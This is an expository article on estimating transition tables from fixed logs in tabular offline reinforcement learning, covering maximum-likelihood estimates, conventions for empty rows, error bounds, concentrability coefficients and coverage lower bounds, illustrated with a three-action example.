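# Learning transition models from fixed logged data in tabular reinforcement learning

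## Markov decision processes, logged data and the running example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose successive actions when their consequences are at least partly unknown. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. In the tabular case, the process has finitely many states and actions, so a table of probabilities can describe how it moves from one state to the next.

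People who want such a table often have to estimate it from old records, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the driving logs of a fleet of cars. The obvious method is to count how often each outcome followed each action and divide by the number of times that action was taken. This works well when records are plentiful, but it is unreliable for actions that appear only once and gives no estimate for actions that never appear. The table still needs numbers for these actions, and those numbers will influence which action is chosen.

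### States, actions and values

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph on the tabular case, defines a Markov decision process with five parts. A *state* s describes the present situation, such as the position of a car or the condition of a patient. An *action* a is one of the available options. The *transition probability* P(s'|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s' at the next step. The *reward* r(s,a) is a number between 0 and 1, received immediately for taking a in s. The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines the weight of later rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t.

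For each state-action pair, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. They form the pair's *row*, written P(.|s,a), and the transition table has one row for every pair. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 rows and 100,000 entries, so even a large log can leave many rows with little data. The Markov assumption is that a row depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. This is a strong assumption, and counting relies on it because it justifies pooling every visit to the same pair.

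Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, also interprets the discount factor γ as giving a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9, that probability is one in ten, and a reward six or seven steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one.

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. It may name one action for each state, or give probabilities over several. The *value* of a policy in state s is the discounted total of rewards that it collects on average from s onwards:

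V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The *Q-value*, Q^π(s,a), is the same total when the first action is a and all later actions follow π. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value or Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find these numbers. The *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the Q-value of a pair to the values one step later:

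Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

That is, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads. Every process of this kind has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy beats from any starting state. Its Q-values, written Q*, satisfy a version of the equation that assumes the best action at the next step:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_a' Q*(s',a')

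The table enters both equations in one place, as the weights in an average over next states.

*Planning* means computing the best actions from a table and a reward function. One standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the Q-values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the last equation. Chen and colleagues show that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Starting from zero with γ = 0.9, a hundred passes bring every Q-value to within 0.0003 of the correct one for the table supplied. The number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, according to *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025). So when a planner has the right rewards and still chooses a clearly bad action, the error is in the table.

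One more quantity describes where a policy goes. The *occupancy* of a pair is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in it:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Occupancy depends on the starting state and the true transition probabilities, so two policies that differ in one early choice can have very different occupancies.

### Learning from a log

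A *log* is a fixed set of recorded transitions, each a triple (s, a, s'). The *logging policy* is the rule used to choose the actions in the log, such as a program or the habits of a hospital's doctors. Many authors call this the "behaviour policy", and call learning from a log "offline" or "batch" reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with two easier settings. A learner with a simulator can request a sample from any state-action pair. An online learner acts in the real environment and chooses each action based on earlier results. If it overrates an action, it tends to take that action, observe the poor outcome and lower its estimate. A learner with only a fixed log can't correct itself this way, so an inflated estimate for a rarely recorded action remains until somebody puts the policy into use.

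There are good reasons to accept this limitation. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists cases where learning by trial is impossible or nearly so. A program that experiments with drug doses in intensive care could harm patients, training a robot arm uses up time and hardware, bad trades in a financial market cannot be undone, and sometimes the environment that produced the data no longer exists.

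Passive data collection can still be a severe handicap. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) quantifies it for tasks that run in episodes of H steps. For a single decision, passive collection works about as well as active collection. But in a longer task with S states and A actions, a learner needs on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the optimum, even with the best logging policy fixed in advance. With 3 actions, 10 steps and at least 11 states, A^min(S−1,H) is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Active collection avoids this exponential growth because the learner can return to action sequences that looked promising.

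Theorems about logs usually assume a simplified process for generating the records. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat each record as an independent draw, in which a pair (s,a) is drawn from some distribution and the next state is drawn from that pair's true row. Many real logs consist of trajectories, where each record begins in the state in which the previous one ended, so the draws are not independent. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, make the same assumption and motivate it by the random reshuffling of stored experience that practitioners often use in training. The assumption is made for convenience, and it may partly explain why some guarantees look surprisingly clean.

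Two sets of counts summarise a log of any form. The *count* N(s,a) is how often the logging policy took action a in state s, and N(s,a,s') is how often the next state was s'. Under the Markov assumption, these counts contain all the log's information about the transition table, so the order of the records and the episodes they came from don't matter for estimating it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, where they pool complete trajectories, fragments and single transitions into one estimated process and then generate new trajectories from it.

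Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Jamieson all assume that the learner knows the reward function r(s,a). This simplifies the problem a great deal, because only the transition table is left to learn. The assumption is often reasonable, since the person who sets the task also decides what counts as success, and Chen and colleagues remark that one can often relax it substantially.

The most direct way to use a log is *plug-in planning*. Jamieson's version divides the counts to get an estimated table, runs value iteration on that table as if it were the true one, and takes the action with the highest resulting Q-value in each state. The older name is certainty equivalence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the idea to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s and describes it as acting as though an estimated quantity were known with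 certainty. The textbook also finds it a surprisingly strong baseline.

Objections to this approach are also old. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, objected that it separates learning from acting arbitrarily, and warned that if the environment changes, a policy computed from early data can become a poor one without anyone noticing. A learner who is free to experiment can answer the first objection by continuing to learn while acting. With a fixed log, the two phases are separate from the start.

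### One decision, three actions

A small example shows what happens in rows with few records. The process starts in a state with three actions. Each leads either to a good end, with a payoff of 10, or to a bad end, with a payoff of 0, and γ = 0.9. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, the good end can be treated as a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The bad end gives a reward of 0 at every step. The learner knows that actions make no difference once the process reaches either end, so the only unknown rows are the three for the starting state. Each is determined by one number, the probability p of reaching the good end.

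The decision earns no immediate reward, and any rewards begin one step later. By the Bellman equation, the Q-value of an action is 0.9 × (p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0) = 9p. The true chances p are 0.6 for action 1, 0.3 for action 2 and 0.05 for action 3, which gives true values of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.45. Action 1 is the best choice, with a value 2.7 higher than action 2 and 4.95 higher than action 3.

In this example, a policy that always takes action 1 has a discounted occupancy of 0.1 in the decision state, 0.54 in the good end and 0.36 in the bad end. Only the good end gives reward, 1 per step, so dividing 0.54 by 1 − γ recovers the policy's value of 5.4.

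The learner does not have access to these true probabilities. It has only a log of 101 decisions, such as a clinic with one routine treatment might produce. The logging policy took action 1 in 100 cases, 60 of which ended well. It took action 2 in one case, which also ended well, and it never took action 3.

In the "poor routine" variant of the problem, action 1's true chance of a good end is only 0.4, and the log contains 40 good ends in 100. Actions 2 and 3 are unchanged. Action 1 is still the best, with a true value of 3.6, but its lead over action 2 shrinks to 0.9.

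| | True chance of good end | True value | Times in log | Good ends in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 100 | 60 |
| Action 1, poor routine | 0.4 | 3.6 | 100 | 40 |
| Action 2 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | none |

The observed share of good ends for action 1 equals the true chance exactly, whereas in a real log of a hundred cases it would typically be off by about 0.05. Because the well-recorded row has no error, any bad decision must come from the other two rows. The single success of action 2 is lucky but not unusual, since the true chance is 0.3 and three in ten logs with one trial of that action would show the same result.

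Rashidinejad and colleagues use a closely related example. Their best action always pays 1/2. The others pay 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and one of them appears in the data only once, when it happened to pay. Their example is a bandit problem, so it has only one state and the rewards are unknown. In the running example, the rewards are known but where each action leads is not, as in any larger table.

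In this example, a planner compares three numbers, one for each action, each equal to nine times the probability of a good end entered in the table. The row for action 1 is not in serious doubt. The planner will prefer either of the other actions to action 1 once that action's entry exceeds 0.6, or 0.4 in the poor-routine variant, regardless of how many records support the entry. This raises the questions of what should go into the rows for actions 2 and 3, and what a planner will do with those entries.

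## The maximum-likelihood transition table

Filling a row with observed frequencies solves an optimisation problem. Working through that problem shows which rows the log determines.

### Deriving the estimate

Take any candidate table P and ask how probable it makes the log. Each step of a trajectory contributes two factors, the chance that the logging policy picks the recorded action and the chance P(s'|s,a) that the recorded next state follows. The product of all these factors, viewed as a function of the table, is the *likelihood*. The logging policy's factors are the same for every candidate table, so they have no influence on which table makes the log most probable. This holds even if nobody knows the logging policy, or if it took the whole history into account. Collecting them in a constant c and grouping the repeated factors gives

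L(P) = c × Π_(s,a,s') P(s'|s,a)^N(s,a,s')

and, after taking logarithms,

log L(P) = log c + Σ_(s,a) [ Σ_s' N(s,a,s') log P(s'|s,a) ]

Each bracket contains only the entries of one row, and each row must sum to 1 separately, so the maximisation splits into one problem per row. Each is a multinomial problem, like estimating the probability of each face of a loaded die from counts of its rolls.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008), a lecture note on chains without actions, solves this problem after first showing a tempting mistake. The derivative of a bracket with respect to one entry is N(s,a,s')/P(s'|s,a), and setting it to zero suggests that every probability should be infinite. The mistake is to let the entries vary freely when they must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the condition becomes N(s,a,s')/P(s'|s,a)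 = λ, so the entries are proportional to the counts. Adding them up shows that λ = N(s,a), and therefore

P̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

This is the *maximum-likelihood table*. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2025) proves the same formula for processes with actions, where the logging policy may depend on the past in any way.

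The formula gives the best-fitting entry but not how much better it fits than the alternatives. For action 1, the likelihood is proportional to p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, so an entry of 0.6 makes the observed results over 200 million times more probable than an entry of 0.3 would. For action 2, with its single good end, the likelihood is p, which is highest at p = 1. The true value of 0.3 still makes the record about a third as probable. The table stores only the estimates, so a planner that receives only the table can't account for this difference in support.

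Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived the maximum-likelihood estimate and its large-sample behaviour, mainly for repeated observations of the same chain. Pooling counts assumes that the transition probabilities stay constant over time and that the next state depends only on the current one, and they gave tests of both assumptions. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed the theory for one long, unbroken observation. These results carry over to logs with actions when the logging policy depends only on the current state, because the state-action pairs then form a Markov chain themselves. Logging policies that depend on more of the history needed new theory.

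### Rows with no records

For action 3 both counts are zero, so its bracket is 0 × log p + 0 × log(1 − p), which is zero for every p strictly between 0 and 1. It is also zero at the endpoints under the usual convention that an outcome with no records contributes nothing. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on this row, and every distribution for the row maximises it. The formula gives 0/0, so any number a program stores there is set by convention.

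The literature has three conventions for filling a row without records. Li and colleagues enter a uniform row, with probability 1/S for each of the S states. Teodorescu (2009), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains*, enters a self-loop, so the process stays in the same state with probability 1. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use a self-loop, in a version of the problem where discounting is modelled as a chance 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Gavrilopoulos, Trevezas and Votsi (2026), in *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains*, leave every entry in the row at zero. In the Bellman equation, a row of zeros has the same effect as moving with probability 1 to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives no reward, although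 the row isn't a probability distribution.

These choices assign very different Q-values to an empty pair, as the table below shows. V denotes the best values under the completed transition table. The values for action 3 use the maximum-likelihood entries for the other two actions. The uniform row covers only the two ends because the learner knows that they are the only possible next states.

| Convention | Q-value of an empty pair | Action 3 (true value 0.45) |
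|---|---|---|
| Uniform row | r(s,a) + γ × average of V over the possible next states | 4.5 |
| Self-loop | r(s,a) + γV(s) | 8.1 |
| Row of zeros, or absorbing state without reward | r(s,a) | 0 |

Using the uniform row in the example means assuming that an untried action succeeds half the time, so it isn't a neutral choice. In a larger problem where the possible next states are unknown, the uniform row also gives positive probability to transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a robot jumping from one corner of a building to any other.

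An unrecorded action modeled as a self-loop gets value from the other actions in the same state. Action 3 gets 8.1 because the single lucky record has already raised action 2 to 9, and the planner can take the self-loop and choose action 2 one step later. The unrecorded action is the best choice only if its immediate reward exceeds 1 − γ times the value of the best alternative. In that case, the planner repeats it forever, and an immediate reward of 1 gives it the highest possible value, 10.

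The row of zeros is the most cautious of the three when rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, a planner could favor actions with a row of zeros as a way to avoid later negative rewards.

Li and colleagues' uniform row is only a placeholder, because their algorithm subtracts a penalty that brings the value of an unrecorded pair down to zero, whatever the row contains. Plain plug-in planning has no such penalty, so the row chosen by convention affects the pair's computed value.

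Gavrilopoulos and colleagues note that the convention makes no difference asymptotically if the chain can get from every state to every other, since every row eventually receives records. A fixed log may still leave some rows empty, and once there are actions, even an endless log may do so. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, give an example with three states and three transition tables, each of which would take the process to every state if used alone. Suppose each table belongs to one action, and a logging policy rotates through the actions in order, starting from state 1. Action 1 always leads from state 1 to state 2, action 2 from state 2 to state 3, and action 3 from state 3 back to state 1. The process repeats this cycle forever, so six of the nine state-action rows stay empty however long the log grows.

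### How accurate a row is

A common measure of a row's error is the *L1 distance*, the sum over next states of |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|. It is 0 for a perfect row and can't exceed 2. If N = N(s,a) is fixed and the records are independent, each entry has a standard deviation of √(P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a))/N), and its average absolute error is no larger. Adding the S entries gives an average L1 error of at most √((S − 1)/N), or roughly √(S/N). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many records.

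Action 1 has two possible outcomes and 100 records, so the bound is 0.1. A row with 100 possible next states needs about 10,000 records for the same bound, and a table with 1,000 such rows needs about ten million if the records are spread evenly across rows. When N is below a quarter of S, √(S/N) exceeds 2, the largest possible error, so the bound is uninformative.

The error can be small on average but large for a particular log, so theorists usually want a bound that holds with high probability. Banerjee and colleagues prove one for a log of m steps. Roughly, the chance that a row has about n records and an L1 error more than t above √(S/n) is at most m × exp(−nt²/2). This bound shrinks exponentially as nt² grows, so the √(S/n) term soon dominates the error.

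At the other extreme, a row with one record gets an estimate of 1 for the state that happened to follow and 0 for all others, so it looks deterministic whatever the true probabilities are. For action 2, the true row is 0.3 and 0.7, the estimate is 1 and 0, and the L1 error is 1.4. The estimate is badly wrong in every such log, although it is still unbiased because its first entry would average 0.3 over many of them.

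Teodorescu shows the effect on a whole table. A chain with four states produces ten observations: 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 1. State 2 appears once and is followed by state 4, so the estimated probability of that move is 1, while the true probability is 0.5. The process leaves state 3 three times, always for state 4, so that estimate is also 1, while the true value is 0.75. State 1 appears only at the end, so the data contain no transitions out of it. The convention therefore makes it a self-loop, although all four states are equally likely to follow it in the original chain. When Teodorescu generates ten new sequences from the estimated table, most of them get stuck in state 1.

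When the counts are large, large-sample theory describes the errors in more detail. Su and colleagues show that, under conditions on how often pairs recur, the error in each row, multiplied by √N(s,a), approaches a normal distribution, and errors in different rows become independent. For action 1, this gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.05. For the estimated row for action 2, the same formula gives √(1 × 0/1) = 0, so a confidence interval based on it would have zero width even though this estimate is the least reliable in the table.

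The choice of error measure also matters. Statisticians often use *relative entropy*, Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) log(P(s'|s,a)/P̂(s'|s,a)), which penalises estimates that are far too low. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, describes the classical result that if every next state has positive probability, 2N times the relative entropy approaches a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. This suggests a typical error of about (S − 1)/(2N), or 0.005 for action 1. But the result requires the row to stay fixed while N grows without limit, and Mourtada stresses that this limits the estimate as well as the theorem. If a possible next state is missing from the records, its estimated probability is 0, so the formula divides by 0 and the relative entropy is infinite.

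A next state with a true chance of 1% is missing from 100 independent records with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table then gives that state probability zero, which makes the relative entropy infinite. Adding one to every count makes it finite. The L1 error from the omission is only about 0.02 if the other entries are right, and planning averages over next states, so relative entropy can exaggerate the practical harm. But the omission is serious when the missing state is much better or worse than the others.

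Rows with one dominant outcome are easier to estimate, because P(1 − P) is small for every entry. Karabag and Topcu use this in an estimator for nearly deterministic environments. It adds √N to the count of the most frequent next state and divides every count by N + √N. If that state is the dominant one, with true probability p, the mean squared error of its entry is N(1 − p)/(N + √N)², compared with p(1 − p)/N for plain frequencies. With 100 records, their estimator has the lower error when p is above about 0.83.

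At that sample size, the estimator reduces squared error by at most about 17%. This advantage comes entirely from prior knowledge that the environment is nearly deterministic, and the estimator makes the estimate worse when that assumption is wrong. For action 1, it raises a correct estimate of 0.6 to 70/110, or about 0.64. It doesn't help action 2 either, since (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) is still 1.

### Records that come from trajectories

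The derivation of the maximum-likelihood table used only the Markov assumption, so the formula is the same whether the records are independent draws or successive steps of a trajectory. The sampling distribution of the estimate does change. In a trajectory, the outcome of one step affects whether the process returns to the same state-action pair, so the count N(s,a) can depend on the outcomes.

Karabag and Topcu illustrate this with a state that the process either stays in or leaves permanently. Suppose it leaves with probability 0.3 at each step, and the log contains one path. If it leaves on the first step, the estimated chance of leaving is 1. If it leaves on the second, the estimate is 1/2, on the third 1/3, and so on. The probability-weighted average of these estimates is about 0.52, which is 0.22 too high. Karabag and Topcu report 0.22 as the largest bias in this example across all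 leaving probabilities.

A logging policy that reacts to results can cause the same problem. If a clinic tries action 2 on successive patients and abandons it after the first bad end, its records always finish with a failure. Its estimate of the success rate is then about 0.17 on average, when the true rate is 0.3. Pooling the counts of many such clinics removes the bias, because each clinic then counts in proportion to its number of patients, and those with long runs of successes have more patients. Karabag and Topcu also mention using only the first record from each state. This removes the bias but discards most of the data, so the estimate varies widely.

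Pooling also assumes that all the paths follow the same table. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) splits the error of a pooled row into sampling noise and error from differences between the paths' own rows. The second part is at most the largest such difference, and longer paths alone need not reduce it.

Dependence makes the guarantees harder to prove, though it seems to cost little in the overall rate. Karabag and Topcu use a concentration bound that allows the number of records to be random and to depend on earlier outcomes. They show that a row's L1 error is at most γε with probability 1 − δ once the row has

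(40S/ε²) × log(1/ε) × log(5/(3δ))

records, not counting those in which the process stopped. The factor S/ε² is the same as in the independent case. The constants are generous: for 100 states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 3.2 million records in a single row, while the simple calculation for the average error gave about 10,000.

From this they derive how many independent paths a learner needs for plug-in planning to come within ε of the best value. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term is

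Sγ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² x_min)

where x_min is the expected number of times per path that the logging policy visits the pair it visits least. A pair that it never visits makes the bound infinite, as action 3 does in the running example if the logging policy never takes it. Their result for evaluating one given policy is more forgiving. It ignores pairs that this policy hardly ever visits and can be finite even when the log leaves parts of the problem unexplored.

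Banerjee and colleagues set a stricter goal of keeping the L1 error of every row of the table below ε, using a single trajectory whose logging policy may depend on the entire past. They need the expected time before the process returns to any state-action pair to stay below a fixed limit. They also need the process to "mix", meaning that a change to one past pair affects the distribution of what follows less and less over time.

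If the effects of past changes add up to a finite total, the theorem of Banerjee and colleagues requires on the order of S²A² steps for a given accuracy ε. If the effects fade exponentially, the requirement falls to about S²A, and no estimator can then improve on the observed frequencies by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The S²A figure fits the error rate for single rows, since there are SA rows and each needs a number of records proportional to S. With 100 states and 10 actions, S²A is 100,000 and S²A² is 1,000,000, before the factors that depend on ε. Banerjee and colleagues warn practitioners against assuming that a logging policy depends only on the current state, since they know of no general way to establish exponential mixing when it doesn't.

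Estimating the table accurately is a stricter goal than finding a good policy. Li and colleagues point out that their penalised planner can succeed with far fewer than S²A records, which is too few to estimate the whole table reliably.

Su and colleagues relax the limit on return times by letting a pair become rarer as the log goes on, provided the expected gap before the i-th return grows no faster than i^α for some α below 1. A log of n steps then contains at least on the order of n^(1/(1+α)) visits to the pair, which still grows without limit. They also prove that if the logging policy eventually stops visiting some pairs, no estimator of the transition probabilities can have a limiting distribution of this kind, however one scales its error. Banerjee and colleagues' proof of optimality also relies on missing visits. A log that is too short has a substantial chance of missing at least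 one pair, and two environments that differ only in that pair's row would then produce identical logs.

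## Which state-action pairs a log covers

If each of n independent records has probability p of containing a particular state-action pair, the whole log misses the pair with probability (1 − p)^n. The log must have about 3/p records for a 95% chance of containing the pair at least once. That is 300 records for a treatment that a clinic chooses for 1% of its patients, and 3,000 for one that it chooses for 0.1%.

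A count of zero is therefore hard to interpret. In the running example, action 3 doesn't occur in 101 decisions because the logging policy never takes it. But a policy that took it 3% of the time would also produce no occurrences in 101 decisions about one time in twenty. The counts don't show whether the clinic rules out an action or uses it occasionally, but a longer log would supply data on the action only in the second case.

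When the table is large, a log almost certainly misses some state-action pairs. If 1,000 pairs are equally likely, a log of 1,000 records misses about 368 of them on average, and it takes about 7,000 records to bring that average below one. Real logs are usually less even, so their rarest pairs take many more records to appear.

The probability p depends on the method of data collection, and Xiao and colleagues distinguish two methods in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. With a simulator, drawing pairs uniformly gives every pair p = 1/(SA) in any environment. Without one, a logging policy usually has to begin in a start state and act from there. The chance of recording a pair is then the chance of reaching its state multiplied by the chance of choosing the action there. Reaching the state may require a long series of earlier actions, so p depends on the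 transition table that the learner is trying to estimate.

### Concentrability coefficients

A gap matters most when a good policy would run into it. To measure this, theorists compare a policy's occupancy d^π(s,a) with the log's sampling frequency μ(s,a), the probability that a record concerns the pair (s,a). A *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two. The all-policy version takes the maximum over every policy π as well as every pair:

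C_all = max_π max_(s,a) d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

The single-policy version, C*, uses only the occupancy d* of an optimal policy:

C* = max_(s,a) d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

If both frequencies are zero for a pair, its ratio counts as zero. In the running example, what happens at the two ends is already given, so we only need to compare frequencies at the decision. Suppose the logging policy takes the three actions with probabilities 100/101, 1/101 and 0. The optimal policy always takes action 1, which gives C* = 1/(100/101) = 1.01. The ratio is 101 for a policy that always takes action 2 and infinite for one that always takes action 3, so C_all is infinite.

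C* is never below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 1. A value of 1 means that pairs appear in the log exactly as often as they do under the optimal policy, and Li and colleagues describe data close to this as expert data. If C* is 50, some pair is fifty times rarer in the log than under the optimal policy. If C* is finite, every row that the optimal policy uses will eventually accumulate data as the log grows, but if it is infinite, at least one of those rows stays empty in a log of any length.

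Requiring a finite C_all is much stricter than requiring a finite C*, since the log must then include every pair that any policy could reach. Li and colleagues list analyses from 2007 to 2021 that rely on this condition. However, a low C* doesn't make plug-in planning safe. In the running example, C* is almost as low as it can be, yet the planner still chooses action 2 because that action's only record happened to have a good outcome. A planner that treats every row as accurate can be misled by any row, including those that the optimal policy never uses. The guarantees based on C* therefore apply to methods that penalize rows with few records.

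Nobody can calculate C* from the log alone either, because it depends on the optimal policy and its occupancy, and both depend on the true transition table. C* is mainly useful for stating a theorem's assumptions.

C* can also overstate a problem. Suppose there are ten states, and an optimal policy spends 91% of its discounted time in one of them and 1% in each of the other nine. If the log covers the ten pairs on the optimal path equally, at 10% each, then C* = 0.91/0.1 = 9.1. That looks like a serious mismatch, although a tenth of the log is about the busiest pair. Li and colleagues' clipped coefficient limits how much a frequently visited pair can count:

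C*_clipped = max_(s,a) min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a)

With ten states the cap is 0.1, so the coefficient in this example falls to 1. The clipped coefficient can be as low as 1/S, but Li and colleagues caution that very small values require an optimal policy that spends nearly all its time in a few states, and that real data often aren't like this. If a row on the optimal path is empty, both the clipped and unclipped coefficients are infinite.

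*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) concludes that when C* is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions. This holds in the worst case, but C* is infinite whether the optimal policy spends half its time in a pair missing from the log or almost none, so it doesn't indicate how much value is at stake.

Li, Zhan and colleagues, in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, define a partial coefficient C*(σ) that makes this distinction. To compute it, one leaves out pairs that account for at most a share σ of the optimal policy's visits, chosen to make the largest remaining ratio as small as possible. If the log in the ten-state example omits one of the rare pairs and covers the other nine equally, C* is infinite but C*(0.01) is 0.91/(1/9), or about 8.2. The paper uses the coefficient for learners that can collect some new data, and shows that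 the amount they need may be roughly proportional to σ. A learner with only a fixed log cannot collect data on the missing pairs.

### The cost of a logging policy chosen in advance

The coefficients depend on the log's frequencies, but a sensible logging policy can't in general keep them from becoming extreme. Xiao and colleagues show this with a lower bound of order A^min(S−1,H)/ε² episodes for tasks of H steps.

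Their proof uses a chain that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action advances to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end with no way back. Only the correct action in the last state of the chain can bring a reward. After the logging policy is chosen, an opponent builds the chain so that the action that advances is always the one the policy is least likely to take. With A actions, that action has probability at most 1/A, so an episode reaches the end with probability at most 1/A^H.

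With 2 actions and 20 steps, a logging policy that chooses at random completes the chain with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once per million episodes. C* is therefore about a million, since the optimal policy reaches the last pair in every episode. Yet the environment has only 21 states, including the dead end, and 42 state-action pairs. Drawing pairs uniformly would take 42 draws on average to record the last pair. An active learner that remembers which actions failed needs at most 21 episodes to complete the chain, because each failure identifies one wrong action and there are only 20 to find.

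One visit to the end is usually not enough. In the proof, the final reward is noisy, with a mean of either 2ε or −2ε, and the learner has to find out which in order to know whether the end is worth reaching. Xiao and colleagues show that any method can fail with probability δ or more if the number of episodes is at most

A^H × ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²)

For the 20-step chain with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 21 million episodes. The factor A^H arises because few episodes reach the end of the chain. The remaining factor is the number of visits needed to tell the two means apart, about 20 here. The argument also works with known rewards, because an uncertain transition to a good or bad end state can replace the noisy reward.

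Each link in the chain needs its own state and the dead end needs one more, so the exponent can't exceed S − 1 in this construction. With discounting, the exponent also stops growing once rewards are too distant to matter. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a reward of 1 is worth less than 2ε if it is more than 15 steps away, so the exponent is at most 16.

In this worst case, no logging policy does better than choosing uniformly at random. If a policy takes one of two actions 90% of the time in every state, the opponent can make the other action the one that advances. The chance of completing 20 steps then drops from 1 in 10⁶ to 1 in 10²⁰. The theorem applies when nothing is known about the environment in advance. Someone who knows the environment well may choose a better policy than random.

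Xiao and colleagues find that logging with a good policy, a *warm start*, doesn't make the task easier in the worst case. If the reward at the end of the chain is worth 2ε, a logging policy that almost never gets there is still within 2ε of the optimum, but its log almost never covers the pairs that would improve it. Finding a policy within ε of the optimum requires discovering that reward, which takes as many episodes as before.

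Coverage affects how much one should conclude from published successes. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues examined benchmarks for learning from logs and found that promising results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such logs cover the good actions well and also contain some alternatives. Xiao and colleagues consider this way of collecting data unrealistic and warn that it favours methods designed to exploit it.

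Coverage remains manageable when episodes are short. Under random logging, any particular sequence of H actions has probability 1/A^H, which for a fixed H doesn't shrink as the number of states grows. Xiao and colleagues show that plug-in planning on such a log comes within polynomial factors of the lower bound. They don't expect more cautious methods to do much better in the worst case, because those methods would be working from the same incomplete log.

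The paper draws the same conclusion for a fixed number of states and episodes of any length, but its argument for this case has a gap. It treats choosing an action at random on every visit to a state as equivalent to picking one fixed policy at random and keeping to it. These differ when the process returns to a state. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and that in the first state one action stays there while the other leads to the second state, which is a dead end. Starting from the first state, a policy that always stays is certain to be there after 20 steps, but random choice has only about a one in a million chance. The ratio of these probabilities is about a million, while the paper's bound allows at most 4. The lower bound doesn't depend on this step, but the claim that having few states is enough to keep long tasks manageable needs a different proof.

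### Long-run averages and single trajectories

Discounting or a fixed episode length keeps the number of episodes needed finite. The *average-reward* criterion values a policy by its mean reward per step over an endless run, so a delay of any length does not lower the policy's value. For this criterion, Xiao and colleagues prove that no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case. They change the chain so that, with a small probability p, its last state leads to a permanent state, and otherwise it leads back to the start. The permanent state brings either gains or losses at every step.

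A policy that takes the actions leading to the permanent state eventually reaches it, however small p is, so the policy's long-run average reward depends only on the reward in that state. But for any log size, p can be so small that the log almost certainly contains no visit to that state.

Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, obtain finite guarantees under more favourable conditions. They assume a given number of independent records for each pair and exclude environments with several separate dead ends, so a good policy can recover from earlier mistakes. Even so, they find that the log must cover more than the states where the optimal policy spends its time in the long run.

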